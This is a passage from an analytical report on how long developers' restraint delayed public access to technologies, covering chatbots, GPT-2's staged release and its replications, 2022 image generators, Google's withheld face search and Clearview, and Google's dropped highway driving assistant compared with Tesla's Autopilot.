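| Google's chatbot, by Pichai's second estimate | About 9 | The starting point is unclear |

OpenAI's March plan is the most useful of these because it is the only one that predates ChatGPT. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and Kahn reported in January 2023 that OpenAI might be about to release it. If OpenAI had kept to the plan, the public would have waited three or four months longer but started with an assistant based on a stronger model. However, the account of the plan comes from the same unnamed sources as the rumour, and OpenAI had already changed its mind about chatbots once that year.

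If OpenAI had stayed out of the market altogether, Google might have been the next company to release a chatbot. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reported that Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, gave it first to "trusted testers" and promised a wider release within weeks. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, starting with a waiting list in the United States and Britain. Fortune listed Bard among the new arrivals that day.

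But Bard came after ChatGPT had caused what news reports called a "code red" at Google. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, although Google had a more powerful model called PaLM, and reviewers were unimpressed. Pichai compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars, according to a New York Times article preserved in News Sniffer's *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*. He said PaLM would soon replace LaMDA. Without pressure from ChatGPT, Google would probably have waited for the better model.

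Pichai has given two estimates of when Google would have launched without this pressure. In October 2025 he estimated a few months after ChatGPT. In April 2026 he said that in another version of events Google "probably shipped that nine months later or something like that", according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*. If he was counting from ChatGPT's launch, he meant around August 2023. But he had just been talking about Blake Lemoine's June 2022 claim that LaMDA was sentient, and nine months after that is March 2023, when Bard came out.

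Neither estimate should carry much weight. Pichai was recalling a plan from years earlier, and his memory of the period is imperfect. According to PPC Land, he placed ChatGPT's launch in the week of Thanksgiving, when it came the week after. He also has a reason to suggest that Google was close behind. In the October interview, NDTV reported, he said ChatGPT had excited him because "the window had shifted". That implies that OpenAI's release made it easier for Google to launch its own chatbot. Without it, Google might have waited longer than either estimate or, as Nemade believes, never launched one.

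Smaller companies could also have ended the wait. Inflection, which Mustafa Suleyman co-founded after leaving Google, released a chatbot called Pi in May 2023, which he described to Fortune (2023) as a step towards a personal digital assistant. Character.ai could have broadened its product. An outside developer could have built a chatbot on the models OpenAI was already selling. Schulman told Patel that someone who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 might have got fairly close to ChatGPT, though only after several rounds of training. He also said that a chat interface on another model that OpenAI released shortly before ChatGPT would have come reasonably close.

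Some of these routes depended on OpenAI, so they do not all count as separate rivals. Microsoft, for example, had little to lose in search, where Bing had about 3% of the market, and by February 2023 it was building OpenAI's technology into Bing, according to MIT Technology Review. But if OpenAI had withheld its chat models from the public, it might have withheld them from Microsoft too.

If OpenAI had merely ignored the rumour, the best estimate of the further wait is about four months. If it had stayed out entirely, a reasonable guess is five to nine months, with a real chance of more than a year, because the remaining companies would have had less reason to hurry. That wait would have added to the zero to eight months of delay that Google's restraint had already caused.

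These figures come from a single case, so they can't establish how long restraint by a leading company usually delays a product. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all had chatbots in 2022 and all hesitated, for different reasons. They might have kept hesitating for some time, since Anthropic was waiting for the public state of the art to catch up and Google became bolder only after someone else had gone first. According to OpenAI's podcast, the company was still deciding the night before whether to launch. Deciding against it could have added months to the delay without changing what any of the three companies could build.

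## GPT-2 and the image generators

The estimates for chatbots depend on plans that Google and OpenAI never published. Two other AI cases are better documented, because developers announced working models but held them back, and others then released comparable models on known dates. The first is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI withheld for most of 2019. The second is the group of programs that turned written descriptions into realistic pictures in 2022.

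### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full model and instead published a research paper and a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) attributed the decision to concern that people would use GPT-2 maliciously to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk.

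Larger versions followed in a *staged release*, in which a developer publishes weaker versions first and stronger ones later, to leave time to watch for harm. Commey counts 264 days from the announcement to the release of the full model's weights (its trained parameters). The table's last column shows how credible people found each version's writing, on a ten-point scale, in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

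| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The decision divided researchers. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made a case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but did not claim to settle the question. The Gradient's *OpenAI* asked the company to publish the model. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, also in The Gradient, replied that wider access to AI is not good in itself, and questioned whether earlier tools for faking media, such as Photoshop, were a useful guide. A person has to make each fake picture in Photoshop, while a text generator can write thousands of messages unattended.

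### The replications

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own full-size version of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the project had taken about 200 hours, mostly in April and May. He had never worked with this type of model. Google lent him the processors through a programme for researchers, and he spent €600 to €800 on other cloud services. OpenAI had not published its training code, so he had to guess some of the settings.

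Leahy said he would release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After discussions with other researchers, including OpenAI staff, he decided to keep it private. He accepted that a habit of caution might matter once somebody built a dangerous model, and he didn't want to undercut an early attempt to establish that habit, though he had not concluded that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. Online commentators disagreed about whether the arguments or the friendly attention of well-known researchers had persuaded him. He may also have had less to withhold than he first thought. He later warned users of his code that it had not reproduced the original's full performance.

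Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, made the opposite choice in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, explained how they built their version:

- They collected web links that had received more than three upvotes on the discussion site Reddit, the rule OpenAI had described for its own data.
- They extracted the English text from the linked pages and removed Wikipedia articles, near-duplicates and very short documents.
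- They adapted the code of Grover, a similar text generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, to match GPT-2's training objective.
- They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and put it online for anyone to download.

The students valued the cloud computing for the training at about $50,000, but Google, OpenAI's rival, provided it for this project too. They also used OpenAI's method for dividing text into units, which it had released with its small model. OpenAI had withheld the full model but published enough for beginners to follow its work.

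The new model had a similar *perplexity* to GPT-2 on most of the standard text collections the students tried. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. It doesn't directly measure how persuasive the model's writing is, but the similar scores are good evidence that the students had built something close to the original. They could not match OpenAI's data exactly, and their attempts to get more details from its researchers failed.

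Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing. First, OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and Gokaslan's group had shown that very many people could do it. Second, earlier work on Grover had found that text generators were the best tools for detecting text from similar generators, so a public copy would help defenders. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* reported that the group also wanted to show that such work did not require a rich, elite laboratory.

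The first reason is a strong argument that secrecy could not keep GPT-2 from determined attackers. It is a weaker argument for publishing the model, because many people who could not or would not spend weeks training one could download it in minutes.

### How long the full model was delayed

The public could download a full-size substitute about six months after OpenAI's announcement, and about two and a half months before OpenAI released its own. OpenAI's restraint therefore delayed public access to a full-size model by about six months, well short of the 264 days in the release record. For some purposes the delay was only partial, because OpenAI released a half-size version in August too, and people found its writing almost as credible as the full model's.

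Other groups could have ended the delay sooner. In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but no one had yet published a full-size model. Some had followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided against releasing a large version of GPT-2. The Grover team initially withheld its largest models. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own generator and pointed out that the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 were the same size.

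OpenAI's restraint lasted longer than its technical lead because other developers chose to follow its example. They gave up little by waiting, since they were mostly doing research and there was not yet a large market for text generators. Even so, one capable team that disagreed with this informal norm could end it.

By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to give researchers a complete example of a staged release. Its last two and a half months of withholding did not keep models of that size from the public, so they are better understood as the end of an experiment than as a safety measure.

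### What OpenAI learned about misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that OpenAI monitored public online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse of GPT-2. Those people generally seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by the middle of May. In its November announcement, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

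OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the unreleased model. Their work showed that misuse was possible:

- Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. People had helped choose the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies gave GPT-2 extra training on extremist writing of four kinds: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology.
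- The University of Texas studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after such training, and the University of Oregon studied the model's biases.

Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its best detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated that a practical system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If 100 of 10,000 articles were synthetic, a detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would flag 95 synthetic articles and 495 genuine ones, so most of the flagged articles would be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag only about 10 genuine articles.

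The lack of observed misuse could mean that restraint worked, that GPT-2 was not very useful to criminals, or that OpenAI was looking in the wrong places. After the Brown release in August, anyone could download a full-size model, and in November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of harm, which suggests that withholding the model had not been preventing much. But the test was short, and well-organised propagandists would have had no reason to discuss their work on public forums.

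### The image generators of 2022

OpenAI took a different approach with DALL-E 2, which could create or edit a picture from a written description. It kept the model on its own computers and admitted users from a waiting list. Google described two comparable systems, Imagen and Parti, but released neither, citing the risk of misuse. In Google's own tests, people preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's.

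| Date in 2022 | Event | Days since DALL-E 2's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 with a waiting list | 0 |
| 23 May | Google describes Imagen | 47 |
| 22 June | Google describes Parti | 77 |
| 12 July | Midjourney opens its generator to the public | 97 |
| 22 August | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion's weights | 138 |
| 28 September | OpenAI drops DALL-E 2's waiting list | 175 |

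Midjourney, a small self-funded company, was the first of these developers to open a generator to anyone who wanted to try it. If it was an adequate substitute for DALL-E 2, OpenAI's waiting list delayed public access by a little over three months. OpenAI admitted many people during that time, and in July it began inviting a million people, so the average delay was shorter. A shortage of computers may also have caused some of the wait. Midjourney's distinctive artistic style suited illustration better than realistic photography, so people who wanted realistic pictures may have had to wait until August.

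Google's restraint made less difference. If Google had opened Imagen on the day it described the system, it would have preceded Midjourney by 50 days. DALL-E 2 was available to some users by then.

Stable Diffusion gave the public *open weights*, which OpenAI and Google had never planned to offer for their image generators. Anyone could download the trained parameters and run them on suitable hardware. Stability AI, a London start-up, had also meant to release its model in stages, starting with a hosted version. But the staged release failed because the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

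### How a small company caught up

Stability AI's image generator used an existing method called latent diffusion, which researchers at the University of Munich and the company Runway had published in December 2021. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures. To create a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description.

Doing this for every pixel requires a lot of computing. The Munich method first compresses the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, removes the noise there, and then expands the result into a full picture. Stable Diffusion compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, so the model handles one forty-eighth as many values at each step, and the finished program could run on a good home graphics card.

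The training data was public too. LAION, a German non-profit, had published an index of more than five billion images on the web with their captions. It used CLIP, a model OpenAI had released, to select pairs in which the caption matched the image. Stable Diffusion also used part of CLIP to interpret users' descriptions. OpenAI had withheld the most powerful product but published components that helped others build a substitute, as it had with GPT-2.

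Stability AI could rent the computing power it still needed from Amazon. Emad Mostaque, its chief executive, said that training had used 256 specialised processors for a total of 150,000 processor-hours, at a market price of $600,000. That is $4 per processor-hour and about 24 days of continuous use. The figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and the earlier research in Munich, so it understates the cost of developing such a model from scratch. But a rival could build on existing work, and many start-ups could afford $600,000.

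### Safeguards and harms

OpenAI removed many violent and sexual pictures from DALL-E 2's training data, blocked prohibited requests, monitored use and could ban accounts. At first it also barred users from uploading photographs of real people's faces. It lifted that restriction in September 2022, four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, saying it had become better at detecting abuse. Competition may have influenced the timing, but the dates alone don't show that it did.

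Stable Diffusion's licence prohibited many harmful uses, and its filter blanked out sexual images. Anyone running the program at home could disable the filter by changing a few lines of code, and Stability AI had no way to see who had broken the licence. Within days of the release, TechCrunch reported that users of the forum 4chan were making nude images of celebrities with it.

Much more serious harm followed. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged almost 3,000 to be criminal under British law. Offenders could use open models to make such images on their own computers, where no provider could detect them. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported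 that LAION's index linked to real abuse images, and that outside experts had confirmed more than 1,000 of them.

Hosted generators also caused trouble. In March 2023, people used Midjourney to make convincing pictures of Donald Trump being arrested, which had not happened. But Midjourney could change its rules for every user at once, which Stability AI could not do once people had downloaded copies of its model.

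### Other times to proliferation

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed five examples of how quickly AI capabilities had spread. They did not include GPT-2 or the image generators of 2022, and they warned that their examples were not necessarily typical.

| Original model | What followed | Reported time | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which generates faces | Nvidia published the model | Immediate | Release by the developer |
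| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | OpenFold | About 2 years | An independent public reproduction |
| GPT-3 | Gopher | About 7 months | A rival's private model |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Users posted the weights online | About 1 week | A leak |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | About 3 months | A cheap imitation |

The times range from zero to two years largely because they measure different events. Gopher gave the public nothing to use. With Alpaca, Stanford researchers tried to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. They built it on LLaMA and trained it on answers from one of OpenAI's models, so it depended on two larger companies' work. They soon took their demonstration offline because of concerns about cost and safety. OpenFold's two years overstate the wait for protein predictions, since DeepMind itself had published AlphaFold 2's code and trained parameters in July 2021.

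Anderljung and colleagues also estimated that other developers usually reproduce or improve on new results within one to two years, even when the original is available only as a hosted service. The full-size GPT-2 replication took only about six months, and Stable Diffusion took four and a half. But these two cases are famous partly because the substitutes came so quickly, so they are a poor guide to the usual delay.

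### Whether the months were useful

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes GPT-2's staged release as OpenAI's attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI made some progress on the first two. It published sample output, a detector and a description of the model's known biases, and the partners produced new results. However, OpenAI called its bias tests incomplete and did not consider its detector accurate enough to use alone. It is harder to judge whether society had adapted by November, because no one measured it.

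Some of this research did not require a delay. OpenAI could have studied bias and detection after publishing the full model, and outsiders could then have helped without signing an agreement. The strongest case for waiting was that the studies might have revealed a danger serious enough to stop the final release. OpenAI said in August that the studies could change its plan, but by then the students were about to release a comparable model, whatever OpenAI decided.

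Another weakness of the process was that OpenAI chose which researchers got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board make such choices, so that auditors can publish embarrassing results without fear of losing access. A board could have made the months more productive, but it would have had no power over Gokaslan and Cohen.

OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, defended the exercise as practice. He told MIT Technology Review that researchers would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes AI work, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His objection has some force, because OpenAI's warning drew wide attention to a model that beginners could copy, and the students presented their work as a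 response to it.

The months when OpenAI limited access to its image generator were useful mainly to OpenAI, which could improve its filters and learn how people abused the service before admitting everyone. Those improvements did not protect anyone from a modified copy of Stable Diffusion. Delaying GPT-2 did less to protect OpenAI's own product but produced more public research, which other developers could use.

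Clark, by then at Anthropic, reconsidered GPT-2 in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing predictions of AI risk to financial trading, where someone can correctly predict what will happen but have little chance of getting the timing right. He warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, but still wanted governments to monitor AI more systematically. By then, the technical barrier to reproducing GPT-2 had almost disappeared. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a program that could train the smallest GPT-2 for $20, though OpenAI had never withheld that version.

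Leahy changed course much sooner. In 2020, after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, he suggested on a chat server that it would be fun to build a similar model, as he recalled in Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. The conversation led to EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that later published large language models with open weights.

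## Face search and highway driver assistance

Comparable models followed GPT-2 and DALL-E 2 within months. Smaller firms took much longer to sell products similar to two that Google had shelved earlier. One could identify a stranger from a photograph, and the other would have steered a car along a highway while the driver watched the road. Google feared what people would do with each of them, as it later did with its chatbots.

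### The face search that Google withheld

At a conference on 31 May 2011, Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said of face search, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* He said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. In Allyn's *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (2023), Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book on face recognition, said Schmidt had worried that a dictator, for example, might use the technology.

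Google had planned to include the tool in Goggles, an app that recognised buildings and paintings in phone pictures. People would have chosen whether to add their own portraits to the database. Schmidt later described a more intrusive system at the University of Minnesota, the Star Tribune reported. It could take a picture of a room and try to name everyone in it, with a 50% chance of identifying a person who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online. The system was much weaker than later products, but it was probably good enough to release.

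Google may have become more careful because of its social network Buzz, which had embarrassed the company in February 2010 by exposing the names of the people users emailed most often. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* reported that Google then delayed face recognition for more testing, and that Schmidt presented the delay as a response to critics.

Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, had little trust in Schmidt's assurances. According to *Google Acquires Facial Recognition Software Company PittPatt + Face Recog Background Links* (Price, 2011), Google bought PittPatt, a face-recognition company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, in July 2011. The purchase doesn't prove that Google had changed its mind, because the same technology can sort a user's own photographs.

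Facebook built a similar tool and also kept it private. Hill's article *The Technology Facebook and Google Didn't Dare Release* describes a demonstration at Facebook's headquarters in early 2017, in which an engineer wore a baseball cap with a smartphone strapped to the brim. About two seconds after he looked at a colleague, a robotic voice announced the man's name. The demonstration shows that Facebook could recognise employees in a conference room, which is far easier than finding one stranger among billions of pictures.

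### How face search works

A face search engine works in three steps:

- It collects photographs from the web and records the page where each one appeared.
- A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, often called a faceprint. FaceNet, a network that Google researchers published in 2015, used 128 numbers. Its training taught it to give two pictures of the same person similar codes and pictures of different people dissimilar ones.
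- When a user submits a new photograph, the program computes its code, finds the nearest codes in the database and shows the matching pictures with their links.

The distance between two codes is usually the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Suppose each code had only two numbers. The codes (0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.8) are about 0.14 apart, so they probably belong to the same person. The code (0.9, 0.1) is about 1.06 from the first, so it probably belongs to someone else. The program doesn't need anyone's name, because the linked pages often include it.

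A larger database is more likely to contain the person, but it also contains more people who look similar. If one stranger in a million had a code close enough to count as a match, a search of 3 billion pictures would return about 3,000 false matches. Hill told Apple News that Clearview AI had claimed 98.6% accuracy, but because of these false matches, an overall figure like that is little help in judging how far to trust a particular match.

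Clearview, an American start-up, differed from Google and Facebook mainly in the first step, which was to copy people's pictures from social networks without asking them. Hill called this "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one" in Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023).

### Clearview AI and PimEyes

Clearview launched its app in 2017 and sold it quietly to police forces. Hill received a tip about the company in November 2019 and exposed it in the New York Times the following January. In a talk at the University of Virginia School of Law, she described a detective who had run photos from his unsolved cases through Clearview and got "hit after hit after hit". He offered to search for her face, then stopped replying. She later learned that Clearview had set an alert on her face and was telling officers who searched for her not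 to talk to her.

Fortune (2020) reported that Clearview had 3 billion images and that its clients included the US Justice Department, Walmart and the National Basketball Association. By March 2022 Clearview claimed 20 billion images and 3,100 US law-enforcement clients, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*. Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now lists more than 70 billion images. That is still less than the 100 billion Clearview told investors it expected to reach within a year, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI tells investors it could have 100B facial images* (2022).

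Clearview restricted access, and most of the public never got it. PimEyes, which two programmers in Poland started in 2017, let anyone with an internet connection search for a face. By mid-2020 it claimed to have about 900 million faces. In 2024 two Harvard students combined PimEyes with Meta's camera glasses to identify strangers on the Boston subway, according to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026). Their system did roughly what Facebook's engineers had demonstrated seven years earlier.

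Russia had an even earlier substitute, FindFace, which opened in February 2016 and matched photographs to profiles on the social network VKontakte. Russians waited nearly five years after Schmidt's statement for a public face search, and people elsewhere waited about six. The wait after Facebook's demonstration was less than a year.

Schmidt's fear of misuse has partly come true. Allyn reported that stalkers had already used face search. In August 2026, ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* described a court filing about an investigation of protesters in Minnesota, in which some of Clearview's results showed the wrong people. But 18 Ukrainian government agencies have used Clearview to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*.

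Governments can also search faces without Clearview. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026) reported that US immigration agents were scanning protesters' faces with an app that used official databases. Some of the surveillance that worries Clearview's critics would have happened even if the company had never existed.

### Lawsuits and fines

A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints and lets individuals sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature. EFF, an American digital-rights group, credits the law with effectively curbing face recognition in the state. In 2022 Clearview settled another Illinois case by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

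Clearview had far less money than Facebook. To end a class action, it offered people a 23% stake in the company instead of cash. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reported that an appeals court threw out the deal in July 2026, partly because it had "meager" benefits for people outside the states with their own claims.

European regulators had similar difficulty. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. In April 2025 Biometric Update reported that Italy was still trying to collect. Britain's £7.5 million fine reached the Court of Appeal in October 2026, in a case about whether European data-protection law applies to the company, according to *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026). *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as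 monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reported Clearview's arguments that it does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business.

The law has limited who can buy from Clearview but has not stopped its growth. In May 2024, criminal investigators at the IRS told auditors they had no plans to use face recognition from outside the federal government. In March 2026 they bought a $63,000 Clearview subscription, according to Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal*. Privacy law has probably restrained the large technology companies more than Clearview, because they have more money for plaintiffs to claim and more business to lose.

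### Meta's unreleased Name Tag

Meta shut down Facebook's photo-tagging system in 2021 and said it would delete more than a billion faceprints. In 2024 it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its earlier collection of biometric data. Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate* describes both events.

By early 2025 Meta was again discussing a release. According to MacRumors, which summarised a New York Times report, the company was developing a feature called Name Tag that would identify people through its glasses. An internal memo from May 2025 proposed launching it when the groups most likely to object would be busy with other political concerns. The memo suggests Meta was worried about public criticism as well as harm to the people its glasses might identify.

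In June 2026 Wired found dormant code for the feature in the glasses' companion app. Meta removed most of it a day later, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). Two families sued Meta in September, alleging that it had taken faceprints from Facebook and Instagram photographs. Meta called the suit meritless. It said it had released nothing to consumers, had made no final decision and was "not building a universal face database", according to PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* (2026).

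Even if Meta releases Name Tag, it may not adequately replace PimEyes. Meta has considered having it recognise people the wearer knows on its platforms, or people with public Instagram accounts, but not everyone the wearer meets.

In 2023 Allyn reported that observers expected large companies to release face search eventually, as they had released chatbots after ChatGPT. Meta had still not done so three years later. ChatGPT threatened Google's main business, so Google had a reason to respond within months. But PimEyes and Clearview took few customers from Google or Meta, which could both lose more in court than they were likely to gain from a rival service.

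### Google's highway tests

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, began testing a simpler product in autumn 2012. It lent Lexus cars to employees outside the team for their commutes. The employees drove to the highway themselves, settled into a lane and switched on the system. They promised to pay attention at all times and knew that cameras were recording them, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015).

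Matousek reports in *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* that John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, later said the project had called the feature "AutoPilot". Drivers could take their hands off the wheel but had to stay alert. Google told them it would take the car away if they broke the rules.

The employees liked the system. One said she had enough energy after work to exercise and cook dinner. But the cameras showed another turning around at 65 miles per hour to look for a laptop on the back seat so he could charge his phone. Others texted or put on makeup, and at least one fell asleep. Dave (2017) reported in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* that such things happened at speeds of up to 56 miles per hour.

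Google concluded that an alarm would not make the system safe. A driver who has stopped watching needs time to understand the traffic before taking over. Waymo cited one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 150 to 230 metres in five to eight seconds, and almost half a kilometre in 17.

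Krafcik said the company had planned highway assistance to get a product to market quickly. According to Dave, it dropped the idea a couple of days after the employee fell asleep and decided to build only cars that needed no human help. Crider (2020) quotes Krafcik as saying that the project had lasted just a few weeks.

Google published its account in October 2015, the month Tesla released a similar system, so it had an interest in making such systems look dangerous. Krafcik was also describing events from before he joined. But Google showed reporters the videos in 2017, and its account included benefits employees had noticed. Safety was probably the main reason for the decision, though Waymo also said it wanted to help people who could not drive.

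Restraint only partly explains the decision. Google had told the testers that the technology was at an early stage, and the company did not make cars. It would have needed to develop the technology further and find a manufacturing partner before selling it.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla released Autopilot to owners of its Model S in October 2015. The system kept the car in its lane, matched the speed of the traffic and changed lanes when the driver signalled. Tesla was already working on it when Google dropped its own version. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2013 that the company had discussed the idea with Google but wanted a cheaper approach based on cameras.

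Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. It checked this by measuring the force they applied to the steering, which showed little about where they were looking. It only began using a camera inside the car to monitor attention in 2021. Google's volunteers had behaved badly even though they knew they were on camera.

Autopilot came out three years after Google began testing its system and 22 to 33 months after Google dropped it, depending on when in 2013 that happened. If Google would have needed another year to finish a product, its restraint delayed highway assistance by about one to two years.

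The answer also depends on what counts as a comparable product. Mercedes-Benz was already selling a car in 2013 that helped steer within a lane, but it required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. General Motors' Super Cruise, released in 2017, officially allowed hands-free highway driving and used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road. Super Cruise was closer than the Mercedes system to what Google had tested, and it came about four years after Google stopped.

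### What US safety regulators found

Two federal agencies investigated crashes involving Autopilot. The National Transportation Safety Board studies individual accidents and makes recommendations, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order recalls.

In May 2016, a Tesla in Florida drove into a truck crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The safety board blamed the truck driver for failing to give way, but also the Tesla driver's inattention and a design that allowed it. It reached a similar conclusion about a fatal crash in California in 2018, when the driver had probably been playing a game on his phone.

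NHTSA's first investigation was more favorable to Tesla. In January 2017 the agency found no defect and reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla added automatic steering. A consultancy later obtained the data and found that the mileage records for most of the cars were incomplete, which made the 40% figure unreliable.

In April 2024 NHTSA finished a larger investigation of 956 crashes. In 211 of them, a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in front of it, and 14 people died. The agency looked more closely at some of these crashes and found 59 in which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. In 19 of those, the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more. Most drivers braked or steered too late or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's methods for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving.

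Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. NHTSA opened another investigation the following April because crashes had continued after the recall.

These findings support Google's fear that drivers would trust the system too soon and respond too slowly. Many of the crashes happened in the way an observer of Google's videos would have expected. The findings don't show whether Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented, because that would require reliable crash rates for similar cars on similar roads without it. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a 2019 crash in which the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla said it would appeal.

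Waymo took much longer to get its alternative on the road. It opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, but did not offer the public driverless rides on highways until November 2025, 13 years after the first employee tests. Tesla stopped including Autopilot in new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026, but continued to sell Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system that still requires the driver to watch the road.

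### Why face search took longer

| Google's decision or test | Later product | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's statement on face search, May 2011 | FindFace in Russia, February 2016 | Nearly 5 years |
| Schmidt's statement on face search, May 2011 | Clearview and PimEyes, 2017 | About 6 years |
| First highway tests, autumn 2012 | Tesla Autopilot, October 2015 | 3 years |
| Highway system dropped, 2013 | Tesla Autopilot, October 2015 | About 2 to 3 years |
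| Highway system dropped, 2013 | Super Cruise, 2017 | About 4 years |

The wait for face search was longer partly for technical reasons. Neural networks became much better at recognising faces in the years after Schmidt's statement. FindFace opened about a year after Google researchers published FaceNet, which suggests that rivals moved quickly once they had good methods.

Google's own face search tool worked only half the time, so poor technology doesn't explain why no small company released a weaker one sooner. Larger companies had bought some of the firms best placed to build one. Google bought PittPatt in 2011, and Facebook bought Face.com, an Israeli company, in June 2012, according to AP's *Facebook buys facial-recognition tech company* (2012). Face.com had let outside developers use its technology, often for free, but Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Face.com's Acquisition* (2012) reported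 that this ended within weeks of the sale. Whatever the buyers intended, the purchases made it harder for others to build a substitute.

Social and political pressure deterred others. In 2014 a small developer planned to release a face-recognition app called NameTag, unrelated to Meta's later project. Senator Al Franken feared that stalkers would use the app and asked the developer to delay it, and the developer agreed. Google also refused to approve face-recognition apps for its Glass headset. These limits were weaker than control of a patent or a licence, and they failed once Clearview ignored the objections and collected pictures without permission.

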